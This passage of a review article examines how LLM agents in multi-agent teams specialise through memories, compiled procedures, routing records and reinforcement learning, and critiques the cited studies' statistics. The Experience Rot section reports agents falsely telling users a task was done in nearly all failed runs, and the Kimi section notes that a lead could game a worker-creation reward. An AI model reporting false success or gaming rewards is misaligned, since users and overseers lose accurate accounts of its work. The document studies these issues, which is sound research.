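The controller makes some odd decisions. It kept a physics team for a question about rearranging organic molecules, and the team got it wrong. It also asked for a redesign when a theoretical-physicist agent had a question about planets, and the Architect chose the same agent again. Even so, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ASPEC scored 62.8% with the controller, at a cost of $0.88, and 62.7% when the team was redesigned every time, at a cost of $2.00.

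### How much ASPEC's results mean

Vu and colleagues compared ASPEC with other methods on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. All the methods ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed. ASPEC averaged 69.6%, compared with 68.4% for AFlow, the best of the other methods, which searches for one fixed workflow per benchmark. On GPQA, ASPEC scored 62.8% and EvoAgent, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate a team, scored 61.5%.

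GPQA has 359 questions, so ASPEC's 1.3-point lead over EvoAgent is about five questions. A score near 62% on that many questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Both methods answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but five questions is still too small a lead to establish that ASPEC is better. EvoAgent's score is also 61.5% in one of the paper's tables and 61.8% in another. ASPEC's lead of about 23 questions over the plain model, which scored 56.3%, is more convincing.

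The cost results are stronger. ASPEC cost $1.38 to train on GPQA, compared with $20.14 for AFlow. Its test run cost $0.88, compared with $1.58 for AFlow and $1.45 for EvoAgent. But EvoAgent needed no training, so ASPEC would become cheaper overall only after roughly 870 questions.

Vu and colleagues also removed parts of ASPEC to see which ones mattered on GPQA:

| Version | Accuracy | Cost of the test |
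|---|---|---|
| Full system | 62.8% | $0.88 |
| Specialists without their memories | 61.4% | $0.94 |
| Specialists only, no general-purpose agents | 61.3% | $0.48 |
| All specialists in one fixed team | 61.0% | $1.28 |
| General-purpose agents only | 57.4% | $2.26 |

Removing the specialists lowered the score by 5.4 points, or about 19 questions, while removing only their memories lowered it by 1.4 points, or about five. On this evidence, most of the improvement came from the specialists' prompts. The memories may contribute slightly more than 1.4 points, because the physicist's prompt also contains a few lessons from experience, and Vu and colleagues don't say whether they removed those too.

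The specialists also had little practice, since GPQA's training set has only 89 questions. When the system could keep ten specialists instead of five, accuracy fell to 60.9%. Vu and colleagues attribute the drop to each specialist taking part in fewer training questions.

ASPEC's pool of specialists is fixed at deployment, which further limits the claim that its agents accumulate expertise. The Architect can still rearrange the specialists, but it can't create, cross or delete any. A diagram in the paper shows specialists updating their memories during deployment, but the written algorithm has no such step. The algorithm does score each answer and add the score to the record the Architect reads. If it scores answers by comparing them with the correct ones, ASPEC gets feedback during the test that some other methods don't.

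A transfer test raises a bigger doubt about whether the agents really specialise. Vu and colleagues gave ASPEC only specialists trained in another field, such as mathematics specialists for programming problems. These specialists did as well as the full system, and sometimes slightly better. Vu and colleagues conclude that the specialists had learned broad reasoning strategies, and that removing the general-purpose agents made the Architect use them. But if mathematics specialists program as well as the full system, their advantage is probably a better general prompt. To be shown to be a real specialist, an agent would have to beat its teammates in its own field but not in theirs.

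### Specialists that grow from one generalist

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EMMA*, tested a related system on newer models. EMMA starts with a lead agent and one generalist worker. When the team fails a training task, a separate model call reads the whole attempt, finds the step that went wrong and decides where to store any lesson. EMMA saves nothing for a one-off slip. It stores a better method as a skill, a short procedure that the lead can give to any worker. If the lesson is a better way to divide tasks, it goes in the lead's memory. If the failure reflects a flaw in general working habits, EMMA changes the generalist's prompt. It creates a new specialist only if no existing agent can do the work or if the work repeatedly overloads one. Every specialist's prompt begins with the generalist's current prompt, so later improvements to that prompt reach every specialist.

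EMMA makes one change at a time and reruns the failed task after each one, up to a limit. It freezes its memory before the test.

On KramaBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in six scientific fields, Niu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to measure each part's contribution. The system scored 50.6% when it could learn only through the lead's memory, 59.1% when it could also learn skills, and 64.7% when it could also create specialists. With 76 test tasks, the last gain is about four tasks. Here too, creating specialists seems to help, but skills that any worker can use helped more.

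EMMA averaged 65.4% on KramaBench across five models, compared with 58.4% for the best competing method. Its lead can be much smaller with a strong model. On the harder half of AppWorld, a test of work across everyday apps, EMMA led by 16.6 points with DeepSeek v3.2 but by only 0.2 with Claude Opus 5.

Niu and colleagues also found that a team's structure may depend more on the model's tendencies than on the work. On one benchmark with 83 training tasks, and without EMMA's rules on where a lesson belongs, Opus 5 mostly stored skills, 18 in total, while DeepSeek v3.2 created 114 agents. The number of specialists a system creates is therefore a poor measure of how much the tasks need them.

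### Compiling experience into procedures and agents

An agent that retrieves notes still has to interpret them and decide each step on every run. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by compiling past runs into written procedures or executable workflows. The prompt in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) instructs a model to turn a completed run into a written procedure that keeps what worked, omits failed attempts and, where possible, states how to confirm the result. Another model then follows the procedure on similar requests. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) goes further by turning successful runs into a graph of steps that a program executes, calling a model only at the steps that need one. Compiled skills can also move between agents. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a service that learns skills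 from verified runs and saves them in a standard format, so a developer can make a second specialist by copying a folder.

In *Muscle Memory for Agents*, Ghiasnezhad Omran, Lanka and colleagues (2026) turn a user's recurring requests into specialist agents. They argue that a café owner who always wants short financial advice without jargon shouldn't have to correct a general assistant every time. Their system finds requests that recur at least three times in past conversations, separates what the user wants from how they like it presented, and writes an agent for each kind of request.

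The system tests each specialist agent before using it. A model looks for invented facts, another check scores the agent on ten criteria against the user's real conversation history, and the system merges agents that overlap. The system then runs the remaining agents on six past scenarios and deletes any that are too inaccurate or never respond. When a message arrives, the system compares it with each specialist's description and asks a few yes-or-no questions if several match. The main assistant then delegates the request without having to interpret any notes.

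Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues created 23 specialists for five simulated users and tested them on 90 new scenarios. A specialist took over in 36 of the 50 scenarios that resembled the users' earlier requests, and a model acting as judge preferred the specialist's conversation to the ordinary assistant's in 32 of those 36. On a four-point scale, the judge scored the specialists higher than the ordinary assistant for personalisation (3.72 against 1.67) but lower for accuracy (3.64 against 3.92).

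These results do not show that compiling is better than retrieving, because the ordinary assistant had no memory of the user. To compare the two, a study would have to give a retrieving assistant the same past conversations. Language models played the users and judged the answers, and the users' preferences were fixed in advance. The count of 32 wins excludes the 14 similar scenarios in which no specialist responded. A specialist also took over in 8 of the 40 scenarios meant to be different.

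Accuracy fell most for the software engineer, whose single specialist lowered the score by a full point. In another case, a statistics specialist's code crashed because it used a wrong argument name. The tests before deployment checked for invented facts but didn't run the code.

Compiling makes most sense for work that recurs often and changes little, since the effort of building and testing a specialist is spread over many uses. It also allows testing in advance, which is hard with an agent that interprets its notes differently each time. But a compiled specialist can go out of date, because its trigger conditions don't change after the system creates it and it doesn't learn from later conversations.

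### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Repeatedly updating notes can also make them worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without notes. They then had the model rewrite its notes repeatedly as it worked through the same puzzles, with access to the correct solutions. Its accuracy on those puzzles fell to about 54%. When it wrote the notes in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle.

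In a larger test, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% with notes that it rewrote after every puzzle, 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, and 76.6% with the raw records of past puzzles and no notes. Newer models had the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 40%, peaked at 58% while managing its own notes, and dropped to 48% by step 400. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records and summarising them only selectively, but they acknowledge that this can't work forever because the records keep growing.

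Their results give a reason for specialists to have separate memories. When a model summarised different kinds of task together, its notes were worse, partly because it merged lessons that didn't belong together. But summarising only one kind of task is also risky. When the model kept summarising puzzles from a single family, it still solved the exact puzzles it had seen and did much worse on simple variations.

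### When experience goes out of date

A note that was accurate when an agent wrote it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls one form of this problem "skill shadowing", in which an agent reuses a stored procedure that has not been retested since conditions changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a similar problem, using 400 scenarios in which new information made an old memory invalid. It found that models often accept outdated assumptions in a user's question.

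Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, studied what happens when an agent's tools change without warning. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. One group of agents completed a task on one version, then a similar task on the same version. A second group switched to the other version for the final task, and a third group did only the final task. Since the tasks were otherwise the same, any difference between the first two groups came from whether their experience was still valid.

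The six models tested were Inkling, Qwen3.8-Flash, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse-Glimmer-30B and GLM-5.3-Flash. Some of the changes appeared in the tool's definition, which the agent sees. For example, the calendar might rename its "attendees" field to "guests" or ask for a duration instead of an end time, and the task list might replace priority labels such as "urgent" with codes such as "p0". Other changes kept the format but altered the meaning. For example, priority 1 became the lowest instead of the highest, or day 0 became Sunday instead of Monday. The service accepted calls in the old form without an error but ignored or misread the changed part, so an agent that still used the "attendees" field created an event with no participants.

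With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change. Agents with valid experience always succeeded, but those with outdated experience succeeded in only 26–49% of tasks. The experienced agents rarely looked anything up. In one GLM run, the agent noticed that the tool's definition no longer listed a field but used the field anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

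Agents with more outdated experience succeeded less often. Their success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten, while the rate for agents with valid experience stayed at 97–100%. The share of agents that checked the documentation first fell from 4% to zero.

This is a particular problem for specialists, because an agent that has done the same job many times is the most likely to stop checking. A lead agent that assigns tasks by past record will keep giving calendar tasks to that agent, even though a newcomer would now do better.

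The comparison of one, three and ten tasks kept all the earlier work in the conversation, whereas a specialist might retrieve short notes in a new session. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues stored a single earlier task in several ways and wrote final tasks that depended on it. Outdated experience reduced success from 100% to 47% when it was in the conversation, from 99% to 72% in a memory file, from 96% to 76% in retrieved notes, and from 91% to 61% in a reusable script stored with a note, the closest equivalent to a compiled procedure. Notes therefore seem to reduce the harm without removing it. The experiment didn't test whether the harm from notes also grows with more tasks.

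The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the tests where the definition or documentation revealed the change, Qwen3.8-Flash checked the stored result after every write and succeeded every time, even with outdated experience. MiniMax-M3 never checked, and it succeeded 5% of the time.

### Remedies for outdated experience

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies on agents with one outdated task in their conversation and complete documentation available:

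| Remedy | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the task message | 99% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself in the task message | 99% | 2.9 |
| Service returns the stored result after each write | 79% | 4.6 |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |

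The standing instruction was in the system prompt, the fixed text at the start of the context. Agents followed it 98% of the time on the earlier task but only 4% on the final task. A specialist's role prompt usually sits in the same place, so an instruction there to "always check the documentation" may not work for long. Repeating the instruction with each task worked far better, but it increased input tokens by 40% for agents whose experience was still valid.

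Reading the documentation helps only if it contains the answer. In another set of tests, the documentation gave a value's range, such as 1 to 4, but not which end was highest. Agents without experience relied on their own assumptions and succeeded 63% of the time, while those with outdated experience succeeded 23%. Telling the latter to read the documentation raised their success rate only to 25%. Telling them to check the stored result and correct it raised the rate to 69%, but took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents with valid experience.

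A stored procedure could include the check from the start. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a written example that checked its result, 84% of agents copied the check, and success with outdated experience rose from 46% to 88%. This suggests that a specialist's notes should record both the method and how to confirm that it worked, as the compiling prompt described earlier does. However, the written example was in the conversation, so agents may not copy a check from a retrieved note as reliably. The services in the study were also small and changed one detail at a time, whereas real software often changes several things at once and may return an error when it does.

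## Specialising through repeated task assignment

An agent's notes depend on the tasks it receives, so task assignment determines which agents get a chance to specialise. Suppose a router picks agents by their past results. An agent that does well at one kind of task gets more of it, which gives it more experience and a better record, making the router more likely to choose it again. Its teammates get less practice and fewer chances to show what they can do. This feedback loop can turn identical agents into specialists without anyone planning it, but it can also produce agents that only look like specialists.

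### How luck can divide the work

Suppose two identical agents each succeed at 70% of tasks involving company filings, and the router has tried each once. The chance that the first succeeded and the second failed is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. The reverse is equally likely, so there is a 42% chance that one agent already looks better than the other.

The router adds one success and one failure to each agent's record before rating it, so that a single result can't produce a rating of 100% or zero. The successful agent, with one success in one task, gets (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 2/3. The other gets 1/3. If the router always picks the higher rating, the first agent receives every filings task from then on unless its rating falls below 1/3, which has about a 1% chance of ever happening. Otherwise, its rating settles near 0.7, while the second agent's stays at 1/3 because it gets no more of these tasks.

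The assignment log would now show a filings specialist, although the agents are equally skilled. This does no harm while their skills are equal, but suppose the first agent succeeds 60% of the time and the second 80%. There is a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.2) that the worse agent succeeds on its first task and the better one fails. The router will then almost always stay with the worse agent, and its success rate will be 20 percentage points lower than if it used the better one.

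Occasional exploration corrects this. Suppose the router gives every tenth filings task to the lower-rated agent. After 200 tasks, the second of the two identical agents has had 20 more tries and about 14 more successes, so its rating is 15/23, or 0.65. The two ratings are now close enough to change places by chance, and the division of labour disappears. In the case where the agents succeed 60% and 80% of the time, the better agent's rating reaches about 0.74, and the router switches to it. Once the better agent is rated higher, however, sending every tenth task to the worse one lowers the average success rate by two percentage points.

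Exploration can't show how well an agent would have performed with more practice. If the first agent's notes from 180 tasks have raised its success rate to 85%, the router will correctly measure 85% against 70% and keep choosing that agent. The speciality is then real, even though it began with luck. How often this happens depends on how much agents learn from each task. ASPEC's specialists, for example, seem to have gained little from their memories.

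### AgentNet: routing without a lead agent

*AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) builds this loop into a team with no lead. Each agent has a router, which decides where a task goes, and an executor, which does the work. Both use a language model and have separate memories of limited size. The router's memory holds past routing decisions and the executor's holds past steps of work, so an agent can get better at routing a kind of task without getting better at doing it.

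A task goes through the team as follows:

1. The system estimates which abilities the task needs, such as reasoning or language, and gives it to the agent whose ability scores match best.
2. That agent's router retrieves its most similar past decisions. It then forwards the task unchanged, splits it and passes on the parts it can't do, or keeps the whole task.
3. The executor of any agent that does some of the work retrieves similar past steps and adds its result to the task's context. An agent that splits a task passes on its results but not its reasoning, to keep mistakes from spreading.
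4. The system updates the ability scores of the agents that took part and the strength of the links between them.
5. When a memory is full, the model decides which record to delete, based on how often and how recently the agent used each one and whether it resembles others.

Every link starts at a strength of 1.00. After a hand-off from one agent to another, the new strength is

*α* × (old strength) + (1 − *α*) × (success of the hand-off),

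where *α* sets how slowly the system forgets. If *α* is 0.9 and every hand-off along a link fails, the strength falls to 0.90, then 0.81, and reaches 0.48 after seven failures. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would then remove the link. It's not clear what removal changes, however. In the written algorithm, an agent that forwards a task picks the best match among all the others, linked or not.

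The ability scores are also running averages, so the effect of one lucky success fades if the agent keeps receiving tasks. But an agent that receives none keeps its old score, as the second agent did in the worked example. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the routers need better ways to explore, particularly in teams of hundreds of agents.

The AgentNet experiments tested teams of three agents on mathematics problems, logic questions and tasks that involve calling software tools. The comparison methods included MetaGPT, AFlow and GPTSwarm, the last of which optimises agents' prompts and the links between them. Others used a single agent, such as ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, and Synapse, which shows the model complete records of past solutions. The table gives AgentNet's accuracy first, then that of the best other method.

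| Model | Mathematics (140 problems) | Logic (100) | Tool calls (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.9% / 92.1% (MetaGPT) | 94% / 92% (Synapse) | 30% / 29% (ReAct and one other) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.0% / 85.0% (AFlow, GPTSwarm) | 86% / 86% (GPTSwarm) | 29% / 24% (ReAct) |
| Qwen-turbo | 81.4% / 82.1% (AFlow) | 92% / 75% (GPTSwarm) | 32% / 30% (GPTSwarm) |

All three models are now old. Only the 17-point lead on logic with Qwen-turbo is large, and most of the other leads are one or two problems. On mathematics, AgentNet beat Synapse, the closest thing here to a single agent with a memory, by 20 problems with Qwen-turbo, 11 with GPT-4o-mini and 5 with DeepSeek-V3. The team's advantage shrank as the single agent did better.

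With GPT-4o-mini, AgentNet's training phase raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85% on mathematics, from 76% to 86% on logic and from 23% to 32% on tool calls. (The paper's main results give 29% for tool calls, not 32%.) But training both fills the agents' memories and changes which agent gets which task, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. One agent holding all three agents' memories might have improved as much.

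The evidence that the agents became different is that their ability scores and link strengths diverged during training, more clearly in larger teams. But these are the router's own records, which can diverge even when the agents' skills don't, as the worked example shows. In another test, Yang and colleagues had the system choose the next agent at random. This hurt performance less than randomising the choice between forwarding, splitting and doing the task, so the agents may have been fairly interchangeable.

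A team of five agents answered a logic question about which of two phrases had its adjectives in the right order. Three agents in turn only forwarded the question, the fourth worked out the order and the fifth confirmed it. The team answered correctly, whereas a single ReAct agent got the question wrong.

### FlyRoute: keeping the router's records up to date

The agents in AgentNet change along with the records, whereas those in *FlyRoute* (Li, Zhou and Wu, 2026) stay largely the same while the router learns what they can do. The router sends developers' questions at Huawei to one of four expert agents, which cover cloud services, AI accelerators, server hardware and a mobile operating system. Developers revise the prompts and tools of such agents but rarely update the descriptions that routers rely on.

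For each agent, FlyRoute keeps the developer's short description, a store of questions the agent has answered well, and a learned description that a model rewrites after every 20 new successes. The store starts with five example questions. For each new question, the router, a small model called Qwen3-8B, reads the descriptions and the stored questions that share the most words with the new one, then chooses one agent.

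During training, FlyRoute also sends the question to one or two other agents to learn more about them. It prefers agents with few recorded successes whose stored questions resemble the new one, and scores them by

*U* × *R* × (1 + 0.5 × (1 − *R*)), where *U* = 1 / (1 + √*n*).

Here *n* is the number of stored successes and *R*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the question matches the agent's store. When *R* is 0.6, an agent with 4 successes scores 0.24, one with 100 scores 0.065 and one with 400 scores 0.034. The last factor slightly favours questions that aren't near-copies of stored ones. The five starting examples are important because an agent with an empty store would match nothing and score zero.

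Qwen3-8B then grades each answer from 0 to 1, and FlyRoute stores the question in the agent's record only if the grade is at least 0.7. Without this quality gate, an agent could build up a record just by receiving questions, whether or not it answered them well.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,298 test questions, each labelled with one correct expert. With only the developers' descriptions, the router chose the labelled expert 72.57% of the time. Adding the five starting examples per agent raised this to 78.04%, and processing the 7,211 training questions raised it to 89.83%.

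After 500 training questions, accuracy on cloud questions had risen from 82.3% to 93.6%, but accuracy on server hardware questions had fallen from 69.1% to 64.6%. Hardware accuracy later rose to 81.3%. Half of the training questions concerned cloud services, so the cloud agent may have built up a record faster and drawn questions away from the hardware agent, though the paper doesn't test that explanation.

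Exploration mattered most at the start:

| Training-time exploration | Accuracy after 500 questions | Accuracy after 7,211 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.05% | 88.52% |
| Occasional random exploration | 81.90% | 88.52% |
| Random broadcasting | 81.97% | 88.06% |
| FlyRoute's scoring rule | 84.05% | 89.83% |

By the end, exploration had added only 1.3 points, or about 17 questions. A router without it didn't get stuck as badly as the one in the worked example, probably because the four experts cover different products and the router uses the question as well as the record. Removing the quality gate lost a similar 1.4 points. Exploration also used a lot of compute, because FlyRoute sends every training question to at least two of the four agents, even when no agent besides the top one scores above a threshold.

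The accuracy figures measure how often the router picked the labelled expert, not whether the developer got a better answer or whether any expert improved. FlyRoute was designed for agents that change, but Li and colleagues didn't change an agent during the experiment to see how quickly the records reflected it. After such a change, old successes could mislead a router.

### When the simulation's rules produce the specialists

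In simulations, agents that started out identical or equally skilled have diverged much more than AgentNet's agents did. But in each of the two studies below, either the rules reward divergence or the measure overstates it.

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, argues that competition alone is enough to make identical learners specialise. The eight learners are simple statistical programs, not language models. In each of 500 rounds, the simulation picks one of several conditions, such as a rising or falling market, and every learner chooses one of five forecasting methods. The learner with the highest reward wins, and only the winner updates its beliefs about which method works in that condition, along with its "niche affinity", the share of its attention it is supposed to give each condition.

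With four conditions, each affinity starts at 0.25. A winner's affinity for the current condition rises by a tenth of its distance from 1, to 0.325. The program then rescales all four to add up to 1, which gives about 0.30 for that condition and 0.23 for each of the others. The simulation also multiplies a learner's reward by up to 1.3 in its favourite condition. After this win the multiplier is 1.09, so the winner has a 9% advantage the next time that condition appears.

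Li measures specialisation with an index that is 0 for a learner with equal affinities for all conditions and 1 for a learner with all its affinity in one condition. Averaged over six kinds of forecasting data, the index was 0.747 with a bonus that rewards learners for having a favourite condition, 0.329 without the bonus and 0.127 when learners chose methods at random. The bonus therefore accounts for more than half of the 0.747.

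The remaining 0.329 is a real effect of the loop, because a learner that has won in rising markets has better beliefs about rising markets. But the rules also contribute, because losers learn nothing, even from their own results, and no belief in a method ever goes down. Li also chose the conditions by hand and designed the methods to have different strengths, so there was something to specialise in.

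The mathematical argument is weaker than the experiment. The proof is meant to show that two learners with the same affinities will always gain by separating if there are more learners than conditions, because learners in the same condition share its reward. But in the proof, the number of learners in a condition falls by one when a learner joins it, when it should rise by one. If eight learners are spread evenly over four equally valuable conditions, each gets half of a condition's reward and would get only a third by moving, so two learners with the same affinities would not gain by separating.

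The specialised population also forecast 26.5% better than one in which every learner used the single best method. This is a weak baseline, because a single learner that switched methods as conditions changed might do just as well. Li acknowledges leaving out a comparison with perfect switching.

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents, without specific cultural rules, would develop the pattern of family-centred cooperation that the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China. The simulation ran for 30 rounds with eighteen agents, most often running DeepSeek-V3. Twelve were split between two families and six had no relatives. In each round, agents formed communities, discussed the work and divided their time among three resources. Each community then pooled its output and shared it according to members'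 preferences.

When all agents started with equal skills, the measure of "lock-in" rose to 0.972 out of 1. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a stable division of labour that emerged without central coordination. However, time spent on a resource adds directly to an agent's skill in it, and output rises with the logarithm of one plus that skill. An agent that starts with a skill of 2 and spends ten rounds on one resource reaches 12, and an hour of its work then produces 2.3 times as much as at the start. The agents also differed in their preferences and ethical leanings, which were chosen at random for each one.

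The lock-in score compares the proportions of an agent's skills with those of its preferences, so it also doesn't measure specialisation. An agent that has equal preferences for all three resources and works on them equally gets a perfect score of 1, though it is a generalist. If the same agent spent all 30 rounds on one resource, its skills would be 32, 2 and 2, and it would score about 0.65. Elsewhere the paper defines the score by comparing skills with how the agent divides its working time, but the generalist would still score 1.

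A simpler version of the agents, without the modules for emotion, ethics and social identity, reached a lock-in of 0.979. High lock-in therefore doesn't depend on those modules, though the family-centred patterns of cooperation may. That comparison also gives the same figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on nearly every measure, which is very unlikely for two different models.

In both simulations, the loop works if practice strongly improves ability or winning brings further advantages. A team of language-model agents has no built-in rule for either effect unless its designers add one. Its agents improve with practice only as far as their notes help them or training changes their weights.

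### Choosing from a growing pool of specialists

If specialisation works, a team may collect many specialists, and each new one makes the lead agent's choice harder. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoHarnessBench* by adding specialists in stages while keeping the tasks and the model the same. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, one of office work and one of varied professional software tasks. They gave each specialist the tools that act on one kind of thing, such as email or a table of customer records. The lead had no tools, so it could finish a task only by delegating.

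In the human-resources tasks, the pool grew from 6 specialists to 9, 12 and finally 18, with the most frequently needed added first. A task needed 5.6 specialists on average, so more than two-thirds of the final pool was irrelevant to a typical task.

The larger pool did not always lower the pass rate. With GPT-5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the lead passed 6.5% of the office tasks when it saw only the specialists each task needed and 8.8% when it saw the whole pool. On the software tasks, the pass rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2% with the whole pool. These differences are within the variation between runs. Pass rates were very low even with only the needed specialists, so most failures had some cause other than the size of the pool.

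Ke and colleagues found a clearer problem when they retested earlier tasks after adding more specialists. In the worst case, success on those tasks fell by 34.7% relative to its starting level, compared with at most 5.3% when they added tools to a single agent. Pass rates were so low that this drop amounts to only a few tasks, but it occurred even though the model was unchanged and the old specialists were unchanged and still available.

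A lead can choose badly by missing a specialist that the task needs or by calling one that the task doesn't need, which is a false delegation. Recall is the share of needed specialists that the lead calls, and precision is the share of called specialists that the task needed. Suppose a task needs six of the 18. A lead that calls only five of those six has a recall of 83% and a precision of 100%. A lead that calls all six plus three others has a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%.

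When only one specialist has the tools a task needs, failing to call it usually makes the task fail. A false delegation, meaning a call to an agent the task doesn't need, at least uses extra tokens, and in office software it could also change records that should have been left alone. A lead that calls more agents to be safe will miss fewer specialists but make more false delegations, and a larger pool has more wrong agents to call.

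On the office tasks, leads missed needed specialists more often than they called unnecessary ones. Precision was about 90% whether or not the lead could learn from experience. Recall was 79% without learning and as high as 89% with it. This difference matters more when a task needs many specialists. If a task needs six and the lead finds each one independently, it finds all six 24% of the time at 79% recall and 50% at 89%.

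The same pattern holds for the retested tasks. The set of specialists that the lead called had changed by 13% on tasks it still solved and by 25% on tasks it could no longer solve. The 25% change arose mainly because the lead had stopped calling specialists it had used when it solved those tasks, rather than because it was calling new ones.

Ke and colleagues inferred which specialists a task needs from the tools in the benchmark's reference solution. If a lead sensibly called another specialist, for example to check a result, the score would count that as a mistake. Across several multi-agent methods, better selection did not consistently lead to more completed tasks, which suggests that how the lead briefed and coordinated the agents it chose also mattered.

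Learning from past assignments helped overall. The best method, Meta-Harness, rewrites the program around the lead agent in response to results. It raised the pass rate on office tasks from 8.8% to 18.5% when specialists were introduced in stages, and reached 20.3% when the lead could see all of them from the start. The difference between 18.5% and 20.3% is less than three tasks in 148, so it may be chance. It may also be that lessons about which specialists to call, learned with a small pool, applied less well to the larger one.

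## Specialising through training

Unlike notes and routing records, training changes an agent's weights, so it can alter how the agent behaves before it reads any notes. Training can also teach a lead agent how to divide work, so that a developer no longer has to write the rules into a prompt. The main obstacle is that a team usually gets a single score, so even when its answer is right, it is unclear which agents' behaviour to reinforce.

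### Rewarding a team

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. For language models, a common method has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

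Suppose a team answers the merger question four times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of +1 and each wrong attempt −1. In the simplest method, training makes everything the team wrote in a right attempt more likely and everything it wrote in a wrong attempt less likely.

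But some of that writing gets the wrong reward. In one of the correct attempts, the news worker reported the outdated price of $2 billion, and the lead agent used the filings worker's $1.8 billion instead. The news worker's misleading report still gets +1. In one of the wrong attempts, the filings worker found the correct price but the lead ignored it, so the filings worker's accurate report gets −1. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

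These mistakes partly cancel out over many attempts. If a correct report from the filings worker raises the team's chance of success from 40% to 60%, correct reports will appear in a larger share of successful attempts than of failed ones, so training will favour them. With more agents, each one usually has less effect on the result, so training needs more attempts to detect that effect.

Developers can avoid the problem by training only the lead agent, or they can accept the noise and give every agent the team's reward. They can also give each agent its own adapter, but this only determines where the learned changes are stored. They still have to decide which agents get credit.

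### Training only the lead agent

Moonshot AI trained only the lead agent in its Kimi K2.5 model. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that training the whole team at once makes it unclear which agent deserves credit for a result and makes learning unstable. The workers are therefore fixed copies of an earlier version of the model. The lead receives their reports in the same way as web search results, and training adjusts only the lead's own decisions, such as whether to delegate, how many workers to create and what to ask them.

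Moonshot's reward has three parts:

*λ*₁ × (reward for creating workers) + *λ*₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final answer)

The first part rewards the lead for creating workers, because leads otherwise tend to end up doing everything themselves, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But a lead could earn that reward by creating dozens of workers with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards subtasks that workers complete. Moonshot reduces *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality of the answer is rewarded.

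Training also caps the number of *critical steps* in each attempt, which are the lead's own steps plus those of the slowest worker in each parallel group. If a lead takes three steps and sends out three workers that take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the team takes 65 steps in total, but only 43 are critical. Splitting the workers' steps more evenly, into 20, 21 and 21, would cut the critical steps to 24. Adding a fourth worker would help only if it left the slowest worker with fewer steps.

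The lead can create up to 100 workers and invents their roles for each task. In an example from Kimi, the roles include an AI researcher, a physics researcher and a fact checker. K2.5 came out about six months after Epoch AI predicted that trained coordination would replace hand-written roles. However, the workers specialise only through their instructions. Their weights are frozen, so a fact checker is no better at checking facts after the lead's training than before it.

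On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, K2.5 scored 78.4% as a team and 60.6% as a single agent. The single agent scored 74.9% when it discarded its history as its context filled up, which closed about four-fifths of the gap. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, the team scored 79.0 and the single agent 72.7 on a measure combining precision and recall, and the team reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. The team and the single agent both used the trained model, so these comparisons don't show how much the training added beyond the benefit of having workers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot has not published the full algorithm, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

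### Correcting the credit for each report

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, compared training the lead alone with training the whole team. All their agents share one set of weights. They started with a model fine-tuned on example transcripts and trained it further in three ways: updating on the lead's actions only, giving the team's reward to every agent, or correcting the reward for each worker's report.

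In the corrected version, a second model reads each report along with the worker's brief, the evidence its tools returned and the right answer to the question. It doesn't see the team's final answer. It labels the report helpful, harmful or neutral, and the training program then adjusts the advantage:

- A helpful report keeps a positive advantage, but a negative one becomes zero.
- A harmful report keeps a negative advantage, but a positive one becomes zero.
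- A neutral report keeps the team's advantage.

In the merger example, the news worker's +1 and the filings worker's −1 would both become zero. The correction stops training from penalising a good report in a failed attempt, but it never rewards that report.

The table gives the results on BrowseComp for Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps |
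|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example transcripts only | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Then the lead only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Then all agents, same reward | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
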